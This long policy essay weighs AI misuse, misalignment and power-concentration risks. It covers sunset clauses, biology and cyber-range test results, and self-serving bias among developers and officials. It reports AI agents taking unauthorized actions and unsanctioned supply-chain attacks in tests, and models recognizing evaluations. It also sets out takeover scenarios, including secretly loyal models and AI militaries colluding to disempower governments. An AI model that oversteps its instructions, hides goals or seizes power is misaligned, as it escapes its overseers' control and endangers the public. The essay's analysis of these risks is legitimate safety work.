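California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the safety of the most advanced models, has a review clause but no expiry date. From 2027, a state department must recommend every year whether to update the law's definitions of such models and their developers. This should help the law keep up with the technology. But if legislators ignore the recommendations, the old definitions stay in force, whereas an expiry date would oblige them to act.

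Temporary measures can also limit regulation. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the ban. Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, introduced that September, would let AI companies apply for two-year exemptions from federal rules, renewable for up to ten years in total. Ten years is an ordinary period for a gun law, but the important decisions about AI could all be made in that time, so an AI measure that lasts that long is temporary only in a formal sense.

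A fixed date may be the wrong trigger, because the single project's first review might come four years after the decisive advance or a month before it. A law could instead require a new vote at a set date or when the project's models pass an agreed capability threshold, whichever comes first. Outsiders would have to measure the models' capabilities, since the project's managers could otherwise delay the vote by reporting weak results.

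### Delay, lobbying and false reassurance

Both acting and waiting can have irreversible effects. The OECD notes that the costs of a policy can be as irreversible as the damage it prevents, for instance when a firm buys equipment that has only one use. Merging the AI companies would also have irreversible effects, because teams would break up and trade secrets would spread, and an expiry date could not undo either. But during a delay, a rival could gain a lead that nobody could reverse.

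In the first example, waiting for full information averaged +5, compared with +1 for building at once. Suppose the opportunity to build might disappear during the wait. If nothing else is lost with it, waiting is still better as long as the probability of losing the opportunity is below 80%. If ten points are also lost because the rival's AI then takes over, that probability must be below about 27%. Option value therefore favors whichever course leaves more choices open, and people who disagree about China will disagree about which course that is.

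Another objection is that expiry dates encourage lobbying. Every renewal gives interest groups a reason to spend money and legislators something to trade for the groups' support. Kysar (2011), a critic of temporary legislation, also doubts its supporters' claim that it tends to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. The objection is strong in this case, because the companies inside a single project would be among the richest in the world and would have the best AI to help them argue for renewal. Supporters can also attach a renewal to a bill that Congress has to pass. Some members want to attach the renewal of Section 702 to the annual defense bill, which would leave little room for a separate debate.

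Lauenroth (2025), in *Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation*, gives the best reply by looking at powers with no expiry date. In 2001, Congress authorized force against those responsible for the September 11 attacks without setting one. Lauenroth argues that a deadline would almost certainly have narrowed the authorization over time, and cites the debates over Section 702 as evidence that deadlines make Congress deliberate. FBI searches of Section 702 data for Americans' communications fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, a period that includes a hard-fought renewal. Lobbyists can work to protect a permanent power too, and their job is easier because they only need Congress to do nothing.

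A promise that a measure will end can also persuade people to accept what they would otherwise refuse. McGarrity, Gulati and Williams (2013), in *Sunset Clauses in Australian Anti-Terror Laws*, report the criticism that sunset clauses are a "spoonful of sugar" that helps bad laws pass. To see how this could happen in the worked example, suppose the chance that abuse of power is the main danger is 70% instead of 50%. A permanent project then averages −2.6, and legislators should reject it. A temporary project that they trust to end averages +0.6, so they approve it. But if f is really 80%, the temporary project averages about −2.8, slightly worse than the permanent one they would have rejected.

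Legislators can protect themselves by asking whether they would still accept the project if it never ended. If so, the expiry date is a useful extra. Otherwise, they are relying on f being low, and they should settle the escrow, the independent vetoes and the end date for every authorization before the merger, while the companies are still separate enough to insist on them.

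## What tests and incidents show about which risk matters when

Safeguards have to be ready before the danger arrives, so it matters which of the three risks will become serious first. Researchers can measure what AI systems do today and use the results to reason about later stages. Today's systems are expert-level tools. They match skilled people at many tasks but work inside organizations that people run. The next stage is automated AI research, when AI systems do most of the work of building their successors. That could lead quickly to superintelligence, and whoever controls it could then decide how the world is run.

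Developers place their models in the earliest stage. In July 2026, Anthropic judged in its system card for Claude Opus 5, a published report on the model's abilities and risks, that the model was not close to replacing the company's researchers and engineers. Nearly all the direct evidence therefore concerns expert-level tools.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

The best public evidence on biological misuse comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), an experiment with 153 people who had almost no laboratory experience. A randomly chosen half were given the leading AI models of mid-2025 with the safety filters off, while the other half had only the ordinary internet. For eight weeks everyone worked alone in a real laboratory on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless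 virus as a stand-in. Nobody taught them how, and the staff who graded the samples didn't know who had used AI.

The main measure was whether people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), so AI made no detectable difference. People with AI did better at growing cells (69% succeeded, compared with 55%), though chance could explain that gap. A larger share of them also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. A statistical model that pooled the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6.

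AI may have helped so little because novices couldn't tell when it was wrong. The models often suggested incorrect sequences and materials, and people who used them more did no better. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

The trial is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. The researchers had expected 19% of people without AI and 40% of people with it to finish. So few finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The models it tested are also more than a year old. But a real attacker would have to obtain materials and set up a laboratory, and the participants didn't have to do either.

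By these estimates, access restrictions could prevent only some of the successes by such novices. If AI makes success 1.4 times as likely, taking it away prevents about 30% of successes, and at the top of the range it prevents about 62%. In the earlier example, where restricting the strongest models halved the chance of a misuse catastrophe, the restriction was worthwhile only if s was below 0.26. That threshold falls to about 0.15 with a 30% cut and rises to 0.32 with a 62% cut. Both values are low, so better data on novices would change few people's minds about the restriction. Evidence of a much larger effect, from newer models or on more skilled attackers, could change more minds.

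### Developers' judgments on biological weapons

Developers also judge their models against their own thresholds. A model reaches Anthropic's CB-1 threshold if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic put the model above CB-1 and below CB-2, with some uncertainty.

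The Mythos models may be only slightly below CB-2. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 was below it, but called this a much less clear judgment than for previous models and thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In November, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 was still below CB-2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed, but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump.

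The CB-1 judgments seem to conflict with the laboratory trial, possibly because the models have improved since 2025 and because a person with some technical background can catch errors that defeat a novice. Anthropic also says it "treats" its models as having CB-1 capabilities, which is more a decision about precautions than a measurement. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updates to its thresholds for both novel weapons and automated AI research, so two models described as "below the threshold" may have been judged against different thresholds.

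### Attacks on computer networks

The evidence on cyberattacks has changed much faster. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The model finished all 32 steps in three of ten attempts.

By December two OpenAI models had beaten a much harder network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says this network had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The models had to gain control of a fictional company's research systems without a login for them or instructions on how to do it. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The older GPT-5.6 Sol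 failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Allowing for some luck, this suggests a true success rate of at least about 78%.

AISI notes that it had switched off the models' safeguards and that the network had automatic protection but no security team to respond to the attack. One important Windows defense was off for technical reasons, and a mistake in a router's settings gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. But AISI didn't measure how much a model could help a skilled human attacker, and it expects that better tools, bigger budgets or human guidance could improve the models' results.

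Other tests support the same conclusion but show a limit to the models' abilities. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in tests on real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite". OpenAI rates a model's cyber abilities as "Critical" if, for example, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Before releasing Astra, the company said it couldn't rule out that the model had reached this level.

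These results bear on all three risks, because the ability to break into hardened networks could help a criminal, a misaligned model trying to escape from its developer's computers, or insiders with an unrestricted copy who wanted to paralyze their own government. The router mistake is a small warning about misalignment in particular, because the models used a weakness that the experts who built and reviewed the network had overlooked.

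### What tests have found about misalignment

Tests for misalignment have to find out what a model would do when nobody is checking, whereas tests of ability mostly measure whether it can do something. A model may behave well because it recognizes that it is being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* therefore combines several kinds of evidence to argue that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that the misalignment Anthropic knows about is unlikely to do much harm, and that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely. For the last claim, it draws on experience with earlier models and deliberately adversarial training, a review of how Anthropic trained the current models, and tests of their behavior.

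The strength of this case depends on whether all four kinds of evidence could mislead for the same reason. Suppose, for illustration, that someone initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is severely misaligned, and that each kind of evidence would look reassuring half the time even if the model were. If the four kinds are independent, four reassuring results lower that chance to about 1.5%. If they always mislead together, they count as one piece of evidence and lower it only to 11%. Anthropic acknowledges that models may recognize tests more often than it believes, and that their abilities or inclinations may change suddenly as they grow. Either could cause the different kinds of evidence to mislead together.

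Events in 2026 weakened the case somewhat. During the summer, AI agents took unauthorized actions against computer systems. The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident is the best known. AISI also reported unsanctioned behavior by an agent during one of its routine cyber tests, and later tightened the security of its testing. After disclosures of such incidents, Anthropic raised its assessment of alignment risk from "very low" in July to "low" in September.

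AISI also found in September that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier, less capable models. A supply-chain attack reaches its target by tampering with software that the target relies on.

The findings show that current training doesn't reliably keep agents within their instructions, but not that any model is seeking lasting power. An agent that breaks a rule to finish a task may have no use for what it gained afterward. A takeover would require goals that outlast any task, coordination among many copies, and concealment for months or years. These incidents didn't stay hidden, but that is no evidence about incidents nobody noticed.

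A model could still seek power because power helps with almost any goal. An agent that attacks a computer system to get a better score is a small example. People disagree about whether this tendency will grow into long-term plans as agents take on longer tasks, or developers will train it away. The 2026 tests can't settle this, because the agents in them worked on tasks that last hours or days.

How much the incidents should change anyone's mind depends on how much more likely they were if developers will never solve alignment than if they will. Suppose such incidents had a 90% chance of happening by now in the first case and a 60% chance in the second. Someone who thought a solution was 50% likely should then lower that to 40%. On the assumptions used earlier to compare forecasts, this raises the break-even severity of human takeover for the single national project from 0.73 to about 1.1.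 A person who thinks rule by a few people would be as bad as rule by AI would then switch from opposing the project to supporting it, even though the incidents are far from proof of a coming takeover.

### Why power concentration has indicators but no test

Researchers can run tests with a harmless virus in place of a dangerous one, or a simulated network in place of a real one, but they have no comparable substitute for a country. Whether a coup succeeds depends on what officers, judges and civil servants do when they believe it is real, and people in an exercise know that it isn't. Researchers also can't run a randomized trial in which only half of the world's governments get powerful AI. And the risk of power concentration depends on who has a model as well as on what the model can do, so the same system poses a greater risk if only one company has it than if 50 companies do.

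Researchers can test some parts of the problem, such as whether auditors find a secret loyalty that a colleague planted in a model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* judges the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment to be low. That judgment covers the company's own staff and procedures, so it isn't evidence of what a president or a general would do with the same technology. For the parts that researchers can't test, analysts have to watch indicators.

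One indicator is the gap between the leading developers. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of one another for the past couple of years. That is reassuring for now, but she warns that a lead of a few months could mean a much larger lead in ability once AI speeds up AI research.

Measuring a developer's lead only in months can hide a growing gap in capability. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports an AISI estimate from February 2026 that the length of the cyber tasks leading models can reliably complete, measured by how long they take a human expert, was doubling every 4.7 months. At that pace, a developer with a three-month lead can handle tasks about 1.6 times as long as its rival can. If automated research cut the doubling time to two weeks, the same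 three-month lead would mean tasks about 90 times as long.

Another indicator is how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. In 2025 they trailed by six to ten months in cyber ability, and AISI has since found a shorter lag. A short lag lowers the risk of power concentration, because no company keeps an ability to itself for long, but it raises the risk of misuse, because defenders have less time before attackers get the same ability. AISI already had GPT-6 Astra by late September 2026. With the 2025 lag, open-weight models would match its cyber ability between about March and July 2027, although AISI cautions that its findings don't predict whether open models will repeat the latest jumps.

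For armed forces, the most useful indicator would be how many people still have to cooperate before a force can act. Counting drones could mislead, because a large fleet whose operators can each refuse an order is less useful to someone plotting to seize power than a smaller one that takes orders from a single AI system. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that governments are setting norms for autonomous weapons now, and that these norms could affect how far countries build up drone armies later.

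Models that developers keep for internal use are the hardest to observe, because outsiders depend on what developers choose to report. OpenAI was assessing Astra's hacking ability while it was still an "upcoming" model, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* identifies one model only as "Model 2". Partial restrictions are easier to see. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on biology and cybersecurity, but organizations must apply for Mythos, which has fewer restrictions.

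### How a company could overpower a state

Cotra argues that as AI gets better at finding flaws in software, committing fraud or guiding weapons, only AI will be fast enough to stop these threats, so police forces and armies will come to depend on AI systems. If one company then pulls far ahead, neither human institutions nor rival AI systems could protect anyone from its AI, and the state would have to rely on that company's AI for protection against the company itself.

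The company's leaders could exploit this by selling the government AI that is secretly loyal to them, or by selling nothing and using their best systems to develop weapons that threaten the US military. Cotra thinks both depend heavily on how quickly AI improves once it automates research. If progress were slow, competitors would catch up and officials would have time to notice.

Keeping several companies evenly matched would prevent this, but Cotra notes that it would be hard to arrange and that a tighter race leaves less time for safety work. She is more interested in two rules. One would require companies to offer for sale any model they use internally. The other would require them to train models to obey the law instead of the company, with internal controls that stop the chief executive or anyone else from secretly training them otherwise. An outside party would have to verify compliance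 with both.

The sales rule would reduce secrecy, but it conflicts with measures against misuse. If a company had to sell its strongest hacking model to anybody, criminals could buy it too. Selling a version with safeguards, as Anthropic does with Fable, avoids much of that danger but withholds the abilities that a rival or a government would need to defend itself. Giving several vetted defenders full access seems a better compromise, as long as no single official chooses them.

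The obedience rule protects against company executives more than against government officials, who can change laws or decide how to interpret them. One reader of Cotra's essay thought it much more likely that the executive branch would partly or fully nationalize the companies and control the goals their AI is trained to pursue. The single national project would then remove the danger Cotra describes by giving the same power to the president.

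### The order in which the risks become serious

While AI systems remain expert-level tools, misuse is the risk with the clearest evidence of immediate harm, especially from cyberattacks. Misaligned agents can do damage, but they still depend on people who can shut them down. Power concentration mostly concerns who is gaining positions that will be valuable later.

Automated AI research would make both takeover risks more serious. Developers would rely on AI systems for the work that determines whether the next generation is safe, and fewer people would understand that work well enough to catch a hidden goal. A developer's small lead could grow large, and a secret loyalty could pass from one generation of AI systems to the next.

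MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that people could try to seize power with AI's help before an AI takeover is possible. Moderately capable AI could be enough for people who already have a good deal of power, whereas a misaligned system would start with less and would need to be more capable. This seems right about the capability needed, but a misaligned system could offer to help ambitious people and then keep the power itself, so the two dangers may not arrive in a clear order.

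With superintelligence, a takeover by AI or by a small group of people could become permanent. Cotra describes a future in which every country's military depends on AI to protect it from the others' AI. The systems running the American and Chinese militaries might then cooperate to disempower both governments, even if their goals differed. If a small group had already seized power by then, people couldn't ask the AI to restore the balance, because that group would control it.

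No current test measures these later stages directly. The laboratory trial and the cyber tests are good reasons to act against misuse now, but it would be a mistake to rank misuse above the other risks just because it is easier to measure.

### Problems that can't wait for better AI

MacAskill and Moorhouse reject the view that aligned AI would solve every other problem, but they accept that some problems can wait for it. For example, designing drugs by hand today achieves little if AI will soon do it far better.

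Other problems can't wait, either because the danger arrives before the help does, as a coup might, or because the chance to act passes early. Some chances pass because early decisions set precedents, as with the last major treaty on outer space, which has stood nearly unchanged for almost 60 years. Others pass because people and institutions are slow. Treaties take years to negotiate, and leaders serve for years, so those in charge at the critical time may take office long before it.

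Agreements to share power also become harder to reach once people know who is winning. Suppose the United States and China each have a 50% chance of winning the race to superintelligence, and the winner gets all the power. Suppose also that each side values extra power less the more it has, so that if having all the power is worth 1 to it, an equal split is worth 0.71. Racing is worth only 0.50, so both sides prefer the split. If one side comes to believe that its chance of winning is 90%, racing is worth 0.90 to it and it refuses an equal split. It might still accept a larger share, but once it has won, the risk of losing no longer gives it a reason to share.

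Limits on power within a country are also easier to agree on before people know who will benefit from AI. Nearly everyone in American politics might agree today that no small group should be able to take complete control of the government. Once some people expect to benefit from AI, they will have more reason to resist such limits.

### Starting with misuse or with the later risks

The case for dealing with misuse first is that the danger is already here and people know what to do about it. They can patch software, screen customers and protect model weights, then measure whether these steps work. Preventing a major attack also protects against power concentration, because an attack could lead to emergency rule. Windows on Theory predicts a risky period in which attackers adopt AI faster than defenders, which also supports putting misuse first.

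The opposing view is that preparation for the later risks takes longer and so has to start first. The latest safe starting date is the date when the danger becomes serious minus the time that preparation takes. With invented numbers:

| Danger | Becomes serious in | Preparation takes | Latest start |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-aided attacks on hospitals and utilities | 6 months | 9 months | 3 months ago |
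| AI-enabled coup | 24 months | 30 months | 6 months ago |
| AI takeover | 36 months | 48 months | 12 months ago |

Preparation for the most distant danger is the most overdue here, even though the attacks come first. The order could change if AI speeds up some of the work. Suppose AI makes alignment research five times as fast during the last 12 of the 36 months. Those 12 months would then equal 60 months of work at today's speed, more than the 48 needed, so researchers could in theory leave everything until then. That would be reckless, because they would be trusting AI systems with the research meant to show whether AI systems can be trusted. But with that speedup, some alignment work can wait. Defenders are also already using AI to find and patch flaws faster.

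AI helps much less with legislation, because lawmakers, courts and voters still have to agree. There is therefore an unusually strong case for starting early on limits to AI-enabled coups, even for someone who considers misuse the most urgent danger. Limiting coups and defending against misuse also require mostly different people. Security engineers can patch hospital software while lawyers write rules for military AI, so the choice is harder for a foundation with one budget than for a government. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn against focusing on one problem as if the others didn't exist, citing the proposal for a single project as an example.

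That proposal is harder to judge because its main benefit and its main danger would both peak during automated AI research, when racing would leave the least time for safety and a lead of a few months would give the most power. A government that waited until then to merge the companies would have little time to negotiate limits on the project. Legislators could write those limits now and have them take effect at an agreed point. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest marking the start of rapid progress as when AI has automated half the work of machine learning researchers. Anthropic has already revised its own threshold for automated research, which is a good reason to define the threshold in law and have outsiders judge when it has been met.

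## Evidence on biased judgment by those who would hold the power

Officials who might run a single national project and companies it would absorb would help estimate how dangerous it is. Both groups have a stake in the answer, which can distort even honest estimates. People tend to believe sincerely that whatever benefits them is fair or likely, a tendency psychologists call self-serving bias.

### The motorcycle experiments

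The best-known evidence comes from a series of experiments based on a Texas lawsuit, in which a motorcyclist sues a driver for $100,000 after a collision. Two students play the opposing sides. Both read the same 27 pages of testimony, and each knows the other has read them. Each guesses what a judge awarded on the same evidence and gets a small reward if the guess is accurate. They then have 30 minutes to settle, and every five minutes without a deal costs each of them $5,000 in pretend legal fees. If they don't settle, the driver pays what the judge awarded, which was $30,560.

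*Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers’ Judgmental Biases in Client Representation* (Stark and Milyavsky, 2019) describes the first version, which used 160 students in 1993. Students playing the motorcyclist expected the judge to award $14,527 more than students playing the driver did, and their idea of a fair settlement was $17,709 higher. Pairs with bigger gaps between their estimates took longer to settle and more often failed to reach a settlement. But that could be because stubborn people both exaggerate and refuse to compromise.

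To rule this out, Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995), in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, changed when students learned which side they were on. Half learned their role before reading the case, and the others only after reading it and recording their guesses (Autor 2006, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*). Among pairs who knew their roles first, 28% failed to settle, compared with 6% of the others. The researchers had predicted this difference because they thought it easier to read evidence in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate later.

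*Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) reports a replication of the experiment on computers. Participants who knew their role first again settled less often, but the effect was much smaller. A Bayesian analysis, which compares how well rival hypotheses fit the new data, mostly favored no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still call the replication successful, partly because biased weighing of the legal arguments accounted for the drop in settlements. The bias in people's judgments therefore looks better established than its effect on whether they reach agreement.

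Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, tested a remedy for the bias on 98 business students. Half had to list the weaknesses in their own case before making their predictions. Among those who did, the average gap between the two sides' predictions was $4,676, compared with $21,783 among the rest, and 4% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 35%. The study had only 49 pairs, so the true effect could be much smaller. In earlier work, telling people about the bias had no effect, because they expected it in their opponents but not in themselves.

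Stark and Milyavsky tried the same remedy on 468 law students, who played the lawyers instead of the parties. It reduced the bias in their predictions of the award but not in their views of what would be fair. With AI, the chance of human takeover is a prediction, while its severity is partly a moral judgment, so an official who lists a project's weaknesses might raise their estimate of the chance without changing their view of the severity.

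### From students to executives

Professionals show the bias too. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 auditors from large accounting firms five ambiguous cases. Auditors who imagined that the company had hired them approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for an outside investor. The gap is modest, but the auditors were under little pressure, since they had no real client and didn't have to defend their answers.

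In another of their experiments, members of the public advised the buyer or the seller of a company. The advisers also gave the researchers a private valuation, and earned a bonus if it was close to an expert panel's estimate, which was $14 million. Sellers' advisers valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. The advisers realized that their roles had influenced them, but together they attributed only about $1 million of the $7.8 million gap to this. Advisers on a fixed fee were not clearly less biased than those whose pay depended on the price. A civil servant on a fixed salary could therefore still be biased in favor of the project.

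Disclosing a conflict of interest, a common remedy for biased advice, can make the bias worse. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, had advisers help other people guess the value of coins in a jar. Advisers who earned more if the guesses were high exaggerated more when they had to disclose this, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it. Likewise, a company's advice on AI policy isn't safe to follow just because the company has disclosed its stake.

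Experience may not help much. Babcock and colleagues point out that a lawyer who keeps losing can blame unfair judges instead of poor predictions. Stark and Milyavsky cite a study of 2,000 California trials in which plaintiffs had turned down offers better than the eventual verdict 61% of the time, and defendants 24%. Some of those refusals were reasonable gambles that lost, but the rates didn't vary with the lawyers' years of experience. Stark and Milyavsky also report that researchers who asked practicing lawyers to list weaknesses in their real cases couldn't reproduce the improvement seen in students. Executives have even less chance to learn from their mistakes about AI takeover, since no takeover has happened yet.

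Bias is also harder to prove in AI executives than in students, because executives chose their roles. Experimenters assign students to roles at random, so a difference between the two sides must come from the role. But someone who already believed that a careful company should lead might join one for that reason, and their interests would then match the belief without having caused it. Executives also spend years in the role, among colleagues who mostly share their views and with far more at stake than a few dollars, which could make their bias stronger than the students'. The experiments are good evidence about the direction of bias to expect from executives, but not about its size.

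### Why the most responsible developer might race

A 2023 post on the forum LessWrong explains how a developer could decide to race without bad intentions. Suppose the head of an AI company worries most about other people misusing advanced AI and thinks their own company is the most ethical contender. (Much of what the post calls misuse is power concentration under the definitions used here.) It then seems right to build advanced AI first and make it strong enough to defend against the others. To do this, the company should develop as fast as it can and release only as much as it must to raise money. Someone who mainly fears misalignment would conclude the opposite, because racing leaves less time to make AI safe.

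The weak point in a company's case for racing is its belief that it is the most ethical, because if five companies race for this reason, at least four of them are wrong.

An invented example shows the harm this can do. Two companies are equally likely to win, and each estimates the loss at 0.5 if its rival wins and 0.1 if it wins itself, on a scale where AI takeover is a loss of 1. By racing, a company raises its own chance of winning by 20 percentage points and the chance of AI takeover by 5. On its own estimates, racing reduces the expected loss from a rival's win by 0.08 (0.2 × 0.4) and adds 0.05 from AI takeover, so it races. The other company reasons the same way and races too. Their chances of winning are then equal again, and AI takeover is 10 percentage points more likely than if neither had raced.

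Each company needs to believe that its rival's victory would be at least 0.25 worse than its own. A moderate bias could lead both companies to believe this even if they would behave alike. The argument can still be right sometimes, since one contender might be much more dangerous than another, but the contenders are poorly placed to judge that.

### What developers say about leading

OpenAI and Anthropic have both given versions of this argument. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said it had to be at the cutting edge of AI to influence how the technology affects society. Anthropic has long argued that if powerful AI is coming anyway, developers who care about safety should be at the frontier instead of leaving it to those who care less. Both also say safety research requires access to the strongest models, a separate reason that outsiders can check more easily.

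In its charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project with good values that comes close to building AGI before it does. Few companies say when they would give up a lead. But OpenAI decides whether a rival qualifies, a judgment that self-serving bias would distort.

In a 2017 email that became public through a lawsuit, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever told Elon Musk that the founders shared his fear that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind could create an AI dictatorship. For the same reason, Sutskever objected to a company structure that would let Musk become a dictator if he chose to.

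In a September 2026 statement, Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, named loss of control and concentrated power as the two ways AI could go very badly. Scribner (2026), in *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most*, reports that he wanted a "narrow middle path" on which neither AI nor a small group of people gains too much control. His warning about one person, company or country holding such power also covers OpenAI. Revell (2026), in *Sam Altman identifies two biggest risks facing AI's future*, adds that he welcomed a federal safety framework. Naming a danger his own company could pose counts in his favor, but general warnings are easy to make. A commitment to specific limits on OpenAI's power would be stronger evidence.

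In November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could concentrate power and escape control. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) lists the Center's charges that Anthropic presents self-improvement to investors as an advantage, dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally, and lobbied to weaken safety bills. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center, warned of a company that "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good", which is a fair description of self-serving bias.

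At Anthropic's stock market debut, Amodei said that an obsession with safety had been part of the company from the start and that it would make a "gigantic difference" to how AI turns out, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, reports that the company warned investors its stance on safety could provoke a political backlash. This suggests that the stance has drawbacks for the company as well as marketing value, although companies list many remote risks in such filings to protect themselves from lawsuits.

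Anthropic's decision to drop its commitment to pause is consistent with either biased or unbiased judgment. A biased company would abandon a promise once it became expensive, but an unbiased one might also conclude that pausing alone would let someone worse take the lead. People with a self-serving bias sincerely believe their own reasoning, so establishing that Anthropic's leaders mean what they say wouldn't settle the matter. It is more useful to watch whether the company supports binding limits that would also apply to itself.

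### Governments and their rivals

Governments also tend to see power as dangerous mainly when somebody else has it. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reports that President Trump wrote "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" in September 2026 and repeated that he would not slow AI down. In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. China's rules require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", so its government objects to concentration abroad while tightening its control at home.

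The same thing happens within countries, as when Democrats in Congress refused to renew Section 702 because of Bill Pulte. Any power they approve under a president they trust will eventually pass to one they don't. Control of a single national project would also change hands, unless its first holders prevented it.

### Critics have interests too

The same test applies to people who warn about power concentration. Companies that sell or share open models gain if the public sees concentration as the main danger, because open models then look like the remedy, just as closed developers gain if the public worries most about misuse and restrictions on open models look necessary.

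Some signatories of the statement against Anthropic have such interests. Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which hosts open models, and Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, a competitor. Others, such as the mathematician Peter Scholze and the computer scientist Judea Pearl, have no obvious commercial stake. Palantir sells software that runs on other companies' models, and in Mills's article its chief architect recommends open models as a way to develop AI safely.

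Executives' views sometimes shift along with their company's commercial position. In 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, who heads Meta, argued that open models would keep power from concentrating in a few companies. He also explained that Meta didn't depend on selling access to its models. A year later, while spending heavily to reach the frontier, he wrote that safety concerns meant Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly. The timing alone can't show whether he changed his mind because the models had become more dangerous or because Meta's commercial interests had changed.

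Evidence of bias doesn't refute an argument. If merging the AI companies would reduce racing, it would do so no matter who pointed it out. Motives matter when a claim depends on the speaker's judgment or on evidence that outsiders can't see. That is a reason to give less weight to an executive's guess that internal checks would stop a coup, or to staff estimates of AI risk, but not to a security test that a government institute has repeated. People with a motive also tend to present only the true arguments that help them, so it is worth looking for the ones they leave out.

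### Correctives

A simple check for bias is whether you would accept the same measure from a rival. A president who supports the single project could imagine the other party running it after the next election, and an executive who wants to keep the strongest models in-house could imagine a competitor doing the same. No experiment above tested this exact question, but it resembles listing the weaknesses in one's own case. The check can mislead when the rival is in fact worse, since it isn't bias to prefer a government that voters can remove. Anyone who would reject the measure from a rival should therefore have to name a difference that outsiders can verify, such as independent courts, and not just claim better intentions.

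Judging before knowing one's position has more direct support, because the 1995 experiment tested it, though the replication suggests a smaller benefit. AI executives already know their position, so they can't do this, but legislators can set the limits on a national project before anyone knows who will direct it or which party will hold the presidency when it starts. This takes little effort, so it is worth doing even if the benefit is small.

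Outside adjudication doesn't require biased people to correct themselves, but it fails if the judges depend on the people they judge. The auditors in Moore and colleagues' experiment favored whoever had supposedly hired them, and Mills reports doubts about AI safety evaluators who have close ties to the industry. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a possible solution in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally choose and pay their own pollution auditors. When auditors were instead assigned at random and paid from a central fund, and their work was checked, they were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limits. A regulator could assign AI evaluators in the same way. For a national project, a court or the legislature would have to assign them, because otherwise the executive branch would be choosing its own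 auditors.

Where a decision has to rely on interested parties, it can discount the estimates that favor them. Suppose officials who would run the single project think it would save 0.021 in expected loss from AI takeover and misuse and add one percentage point to the chance of human takeover. The companies that would lose their independence think it would save only 0.006 and add six points. A skeptical legislator halves every number that helps the speaker's case when it is high, and doubles every number that helps it when it is low:

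| | Savings | Added chance of human takeover | Break-even value of s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials' estimate | 0.021 | 1 point | 2.10 |
| Officials, discounted | 0.0105 | 2 points | 0.53 |
| Companies' estimate | 0.006 | 6 points | 0.10 |
| Companies, discounted | 0.012 | 3 points | 0.40 |

Before the discount, the two groups' numbers support opposite decisions on the project if s, the severity of human takeover, is between 0.10 and 2.10. After the discount, they do so only if s is between 0.40 and 0.53. A legislator who puts s at 0.8 should therefore reject the project on either group's discounted numbers.

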